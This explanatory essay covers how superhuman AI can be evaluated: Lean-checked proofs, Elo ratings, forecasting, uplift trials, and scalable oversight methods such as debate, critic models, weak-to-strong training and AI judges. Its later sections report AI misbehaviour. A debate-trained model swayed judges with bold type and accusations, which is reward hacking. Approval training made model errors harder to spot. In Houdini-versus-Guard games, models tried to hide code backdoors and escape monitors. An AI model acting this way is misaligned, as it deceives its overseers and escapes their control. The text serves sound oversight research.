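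Vals AI also found that models usually gave wrong answers confidently. A score that counts only right answers doesn't reflect this, though it would matter a great deal to a scientist relying on the model. The method also works only when someone already knows the answer. Biologists still aren't sure what metformin mainly acts on, for example, so no benchmark of this kind can include that question. Testers therefore have to assume that skill at recovering hidden labels carries over to real discoveries.

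### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can confirm an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The prover writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called a kernel rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

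On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, without an ordinary paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading full-time at two minutes a page would need about four years to finish them.

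Certification took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for it:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

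The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checks the axioms, since code can pass by assuming what it should prove. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

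Mel Hochster spent about a hundred hours on a human proof that evidently failed. A proof-checking kernel doesn't get tired or lose track of the argument, and people can run one without being as good at mathematics as the model. But it doesn't help with the first of the four grounds, because it can't check whether a statement means what its author intended.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If a definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, anyone could prove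 Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by writing each even n as 1 + (n − 1), and Lean would accept the proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is very small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement sixteen months before the proof, and experts had vetted the one in Lean's mathematics library, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude. The risk is greater for other results. Xena points to a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never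 claimed that it did, but a tester who counted all 290 as computer-checked results would have overcounted by about 15%.

Human reviewers are therefore left with a much smaller job, which is to understand what a theorem says. That can take far less skill than proving it, but the job will grow as models work with concepts that people haven't defined yet.

### Correct but not understood

Nobody yet has a readable account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other unproved hypotheses and lists what remains to be written. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the proof a moment of enormous historic significance,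 but says the rules for its million-dollar prize also require the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

The dispute had begun before this proof. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but objected to companies using them as benchmarks. They argued that solving a famous problem is a proxy for the real goal, insight. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that many hurried solutions will crowd out that work and leave earlier contributors without credit.

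Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. No single person can fully absorb the older, human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medallists, arguing that something isn't a proof if it gives people no understanding.

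That last position seems hard to defend as a claim about truth, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone can explain it. But the medallists have a good point about measurement. People could hardly solve a problem like this without new ideas, so a solution used to show that its author had them. A model may be able to solve it by combining known results on a scale no person could manage. The checked proof shows that Claude and Alpöge could settle the question, but not whether Claude can do what mathematicians who solve such problems can usually also do, such as explain the idea or see where else it applies.

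It also doesn't show how much Claude could have done alone. Alpöge guided Claude for months and chose the approach, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres notes that OpenAI's October results came mostly from single prompts, so although they are less famous, they are a clearer measure of the model's own ability.

People had agreed in advance on the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign, which gave it an advantage over most benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says it was the challenge most often named beforehand as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. The proof doesn't test that expectation. It also gave no measure of progress along the way, because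 a hypothesis is either proved or not.

Epoch AI has tried to use unsolved mathematics to measure progress more regularly. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose proposed solutions a program can check. Each success is informative, but a failure has the same weakness as an unsolved question in BioMysteryBench. Optimisation problems avoid that weakness because a model can often keep making a program faster or a schedule shorter, so its score can keep rising after it passes the human record.

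### Ratings without a human opponent

To compare chess engines that no human can beat, testers let them play each other and turn the results into Elo ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, and E is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76%.

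| A's lead in rating points | A's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game the rating moves toward the result. If S is the actual score and K sets the size of the steps, the new rating is

R′ = R + K(S − E)

With an Elo K-factor of 20, a player rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. If the player keeps scoring 76% against such opponents, its rating stays the same.

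Ratings can be chained to predict results between players who have never met. If engine A is 200 points above engine B, and B is 200 above a grandmaster, the formula predicts that A would score 91% against the grandmaster. This works only if strength is roughly a single quantity. The program that attacked KataGo won 97.3% of its games, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, yet it loses to human amateurs. A rating based only on its games against KataGo would have placed it far above every human professional.

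The method also needs a rule that decides who has won. In chess, checkmate decides the game even if the spectators didn't understand the moves. When two models write legal advice, someone has to choose the better text, and that judge's errors affect the rating. If the true difference between two models is 200 points and the judge picks the better output 75% of the time, then by the formula for unreliable judges the stronger model wins 63% of comparisons instead of 76%, and its measured lead shrinks to about 92 points. Leaderboards that rate chatbots by users' votes have this problem.

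Even a perfect rule for deciding who won can become uninformative when most games are drawn. If two chess engines draw 98% of their games and the better one wins the rest, it scores 51% and leads by only about 7 Elo points. Tournament organisers therefore often start engine games from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws.

An Elo rating doesn't measure how close a model is to a dangerous level. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of its predictions. Two models 200 points apart could both be harmless or both be dangerous. In a contest between AI attackers and AI defenders, an attacker could become much more capable but keep the same rating if the defenders improved equally fast, even while most companies still ran the old defences. To judge danger from the ratings, testers would have to rate something with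 known consequences, such as the defences of a typical hospital.

### Predictions that events can settle

Future events can mark a model's answers too. The tester asks for the probability of each event, waits, and compares the forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which for one question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The measure rewards honesty. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

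No expert needs to know the answer in advance, and the answer can't have leaked into the training data because it doesn't exist yet. Structural biologists have long used a similar arrangement in CASP, a competition in predicting protein shapes. The organisers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, as Anthropic mentions.

The cost is time and a large number of questions. One surprising event says little about a forecaster. Yudkowsky says forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to fall in 2035 a week before it did, which looks bad, but events that deserve a 2% probability do happen one time in fifty. Suppose one model's Brier score is truly 0.01 better than another's, and the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.15. To detect the improvement, the tester needs about

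(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,760

questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the usual standards. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, and 1,760 questions about one election are not. Forecasts also have to come due before the model is obsolete, which rules out the long-run effects of a law or a treatment.

### Borrowing contests and journals

For work that only judgement can assess, Epoch AI proposes using settings where people already judge one another's work. A model could try to win a best-paper award, publish a law review article or enter a short-story contest. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions with the same criteria they used for the pupils. They had developed those criteria over decades, so no new standard was needed and nobody could suspect a developer of choosing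 a lenient one.

Head-to-head contests answer the objection that companies pick their own experts, and they include a human comparison. But human judges could still mark down work they don't understand. That hardly mattered at the Olympiad, because the judges knew the problems thoroughly beforehand, but it might matter a lot in a law review.

Luck plays a part as well. After the disagreements between NeurIPS committees, a single acceptance looks like weak evidence. A developer can also keep trying. If each AI-written paper has a 10% chance, the probability of getting at least one of 20 accepted is

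1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The developer should therefore announce the number of submissions before the results come in. The conference needs to agree to all this, because its reviewers are unpaid and may not want to spend their free time on a company's benchmark.

### What people achieve with the model

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. The tester recruits participants, assigns them to the two groups at random, gives both the same task and the same time, and measures the outcome without knowing who was in which group. Uplift is then

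U = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Where possible, testers should judge success by a real-world result, such as whether a program runs or a cell culture grows. When the task would be dangerous, they have to substitute a harmless one that needs the same skills and argue that the result also applies to the dangerous one.

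Take 50 novices in each group, of whom 30% succeed with the model and 10% without it. Uplift is 20 points, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 7.7 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. The tester can say that the model helps, but hardly by how much. No one in the trial had to be better than the model, and it measures something much closer to harm than a benchmark does. Anthropic's first threshold for biological weapons, CB-1, is about exactly this kind of help.

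It is hard to decide what the second group may use. If people succeed 10% of the time with only a search engine, 25% with last year's model, and 30% with the new model, the new model's uplift is 20 points over the search engine but only 5 over last year's model. The first figure measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, and the second measures what this release adds. A company that reports only the second can truthfully call every release a minor step while the total keeps growing.

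It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. If a share c of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as everyone else, the measured uplift is only

(1 − c)U

so with c = 30%, a true uplift of 20 points looks like 14. Supervising the participants in a laboratory for a day prevents this, but real projects take weeks. Even honest participants may do worse than a real novice without AI would, because they are used to having it and have forgotten how to manage without it. Without a comparison group, though, testers have only the participants' own estimates, as in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise.

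The trial measures how much the model helped participants in the time they had. It doesn't cover a model acting on its own, and if each novice attacks only one target, it misses the effect of low prices, which made hacking agents worthwhile. Small trials also tend to miss rare successes. If the model raises a novice's chance of causing a catastrophe from zero to 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 novices using it will succeed. The tester would then report no uplift, although 2% of a million users is 20,000 people.

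## Helping weaker reviewers judge stronger models

In an uplift trial, testers can see whether a participant's program ran or cell culture grew. They can't check a research proposal that way before someone has carried out the research, or a contract that may never end up in court. Somebody has to judge such work on its merits, even if the model that wrote it is the better researcher or lawyer. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker reviewers supervise stronger models reliably. Most give the reviewer help, usually from another model.

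### Testing the help while experts can still check it

Researchers can tell whether help works only if they know when the helped reviewer is wrong. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design for this called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

1. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts.
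2. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may use any technique, but no help from the experts, not even in writing.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result.

The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in when models surpass the experts, except that someone can tell them afterwards whether they judged correctly.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple first experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The rest came from QuALITY, a set of questions on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

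| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together clearly did better than either alone. But Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for scoring too well unaided (84% and 89%), because the design requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which reviewers of a superhuman model won't.

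On MMLU, the model's help raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims.

Sandwiching stops working when no expert can do the final check. Bowman and colleagues hope that by then researchers will have found techniques reliable enough to make the check unnecessary. But researchers can test those techniques only on mistakes that experts can see. If non-experts and experts both accept the same wrong answer, the experiment counts as a success, and such answers will presumably become more common as models surpass the experts. Researchers can delay the problem by weakening the reviewer instead of looking for stronger experts, for example by withholding part of the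 material. They can also plant mistakes, so that they know where they are.

### Splitting the work into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the model about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat in between. They also asked for facts and definitions before asking for an opinion. With the stories, they had the model quote the sentence that supported its answer, then searched the text for it. In more ambitious schemes, models divide a task repeatedly until each part is small enough for a person to check.

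A long piece of work requires very accurate checking of each part. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and a reviewer wrongly rejects only 1% of sound steps. A completely sound argument then gets through with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so the reviewer will usually raise a false alarm, and somebody has to look into it. Splitting can also hide mistakes that lie between the parts, as it did when professional translators judged Microsoft's system one sentence at a time.

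### Critiques from another model

A critic model searches for mistakes, so the reviewer only has to confirm them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one, which gave the critic known mistakes to look for. They then ranked several critiques of the same code. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

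The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about fifty minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The planted-bug result is firmer, because a preference can reflect style. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely beat the model, but these contractors were typical of those OpenAI employed.

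CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The weaker reviewers were still useful because they could reject some false claims about code whose real bugs they would have missed on their own. That works only while they can check the claims. If a critic makes an objection the reviewer can't follow, the reviewer also needs help judging the critic.

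### Debate between two models

Irving and colleagues proposed a possible solution in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, each debater defended one of two answers, and software marked which quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

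| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are dealing with a single adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths, though people who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead.

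The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could have understood the story but didn't have access to it, whereas a future model's advantage over its reviewers may be its reasoning. The verified quotations were also essential, because without them a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right.

A newer experiment removed both advantages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life, in front of non-expert judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct human judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

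Guessing between two possible answers would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval around 57.6% at about 47% to 68%. Debate therefore made people more accurate, but possibly no more accurate than guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, where debate helped judges who lacked information the debaters had, but otherwise didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

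Developers can also use debate during training, where persuasion becomes a bigger concern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers a question, a second criticises the answer, and in some versions the first then replies. When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding the reply raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without it. But the model also used its reply to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

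### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took a different approach at OpenAI. Instead of helping the weak reviewer, they trained a strong model on the weak reviewer's labels and measured whether it became better than the labels. A small model played the part of the human. They compared the strong model with a copy trained on correct labels, and calculated the share of the performance gap it had recovered:

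PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, then PGR is 15/30, or half. GPT-4 typically recovered about that much on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. An adjustment that encouraged confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%.

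This can work because the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so it can learn which task to do even from unreliable labels. But it may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this could be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because future models will probably know very well how people judge things, while GPT-4 may have found a small model's mistakes hard to imitate. Of the three kinds of task they tested, the one most like review was predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, and the method did particularly poorly on it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical study, concludes that the main limits are the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. It advises against training too long on weak labels, because the strong model then fits their errors.

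Testers can calculate PGR only if they have correct labels. On a task that no person can judge, they could train a model this way and hope it had surpassed its supervisor, but they couldn't measure by how much.

### AI judges

Testers increasingly use models as judges because they are cheap and plentiful. They often check a model judge by comparing its scores with people's, but a high correlation can mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated with human evaluators' scores more strongly than the evaluators' scores correlated with each other. But it rated the best models too high and the worst too low. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of the size of the differences. A judge that doubled every difference would correlate perfectly with the true scores but report a 5-point lead as 10 points.

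How reviewers are asked to judge work affects how accurately they judge it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess legal work that AI had generated at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces at a time, their combined judgments matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908. When they scored each piece against a list of criteria, the correlation was only 0.150. Single comparisons were much less reliable, with lawyers choosing the better piece about 67% of the time. Models used as judges showed the same pattern.

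The main objection to AI judges is that they may share the errors of the model they judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models independently decide whether the same claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability

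F = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. That share rises to 8.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 20% if their errors are identical, because the second model then catches nothing that the first one misses.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to take the judge from another developer, and found that choosing a more accurate judge helped more. They used 15 models from five families and read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

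Adding judges doesn't help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. By a common formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Nine are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

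Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In a debate between two copies of a model, neither will point out a false belief they share. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work through their disagreements together, as in mediation, but models that share a mistake have no disagreement to resolve.

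Some apparent shared errors may not be errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge differed from human scores in nearly the same places. The judges may have had the same blind spots, but the human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. People share errors too, so it is more useful to compare an AI judge's errors with those of the people who would otherwise do its job. AI judges and people may complement each other, as CriticGPT and the contractors did.

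Testers can also catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. But the check can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

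### Panels, discussion and TASTE

Panels can also combine people's judgments. In Carro and colleagues' debates, weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any panel method they tried. No method significantly improved panels of AI judges. Discussion sometimes did harm. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels, the reverse was true.

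*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used discussion to measure the quality of ideas for AI safety research, which even experts barely agree on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

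| Judgments included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion by itself didn't increase agreement, except among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. The 68% figure comes from 65 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 10 points. Recordings of the discussions show why agreement is hard to reach. A conversation can fix a misreading of the proposal, which occurred in 17% of cases, but it can't settle different expectations about how a technique or a future model would behave, which occurred in another 23%.

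For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, the best result of any model, and nearly all the others scored close to chance.

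Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. The models seem to have rewarded proposals for answering the question closely, although their instructions were not to focus on that. The comparison also favours the researchers in one respect, because they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including a discussion with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

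A test scored by agreement with people can't show that a model is better than they are, because their preferences serve as the answer key. Suppose one researcher's labels are right on 80% of pairs. A second researcher is also right on 80% and shares three-quarters of the first's mistakes. The two agree on 90% of pairs, because both are right on 75% and both are wrong on 15%. A model that is always right agrees with the labels on only 80%, so it appears to be 10 points behind the second researcher.

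TASTE can still show that a model predicts researchers' preferences less accurately than other researchers do, and Fable 5 probably did in August 2026. To find out whether a model has better judgment than researchers, somebody would have to carry out the proposed projects and see which ones produced something useful.

### Supervision as a contest

None of these experiments shows how the chance of successful supervision changes as the model pulls further ahead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this by treating supervision as a game between two models. The Houdini tries to get away with something, and the Guard tries to prevent it. Each model has a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. It also has two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The difference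 between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's rating in a game predicts who wins.

Engels and colleagues assume that a model's game rating E depends on its general rating g in three phases:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model isn't capable enough to play, so small improvements make no difference, much as most toddlers lose every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, as is possible in tic-tac-toe.

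The slope α determines how much a widening gap lowers the Guard's win rate. Suppose a Guard wins half its games, and the Houdini's general rating then rises by 400 points. The Guard's win rate falls to 9% if the Houdini's α is 1, but only to 36% if it is 0.25.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
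| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, which makes it look far safer than the others, but at this gap the estimate for debate is hardly better than chance. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

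The percentages are calculations from fitted curves, not observed win rates. They describe a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every link must succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the best chance of success, but extra links don't always help. When α is 1 for both players and the game is even between models of equal general ability, one Guard facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into two 200-point links lowers the chance to 6%, because each link succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points at equal ability, one link succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time.

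These results partly support using the gap as a warning, since the estimated chance of success generally falls as the gap widens. But the chance at a 400-point gap varies widely between games, so a company can't pick one gap at which supervision becomes unsafe. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better than weaker ones, but stronger Houdinis hardly did, so for a single link in those games the Guard's own ability matters more than its distance from the Houdini. The company would also have to decide which gap to watch, because if it always supervises its newest model with the previous one, that gap may stay small for years while the gap between the models and its human staff keeps growing.

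The games differ from real review in several ways. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were told to, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. A model under review may not be trying to deceive anyone, although Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make its mistakes harder to see. The calculation for chains assumes that the links succeed or fail independently, but models that share errors might all miss the same thing. Every Guard was also a model, so a person might do better or worse than these estimates. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people judged more accurately than the models of the time.
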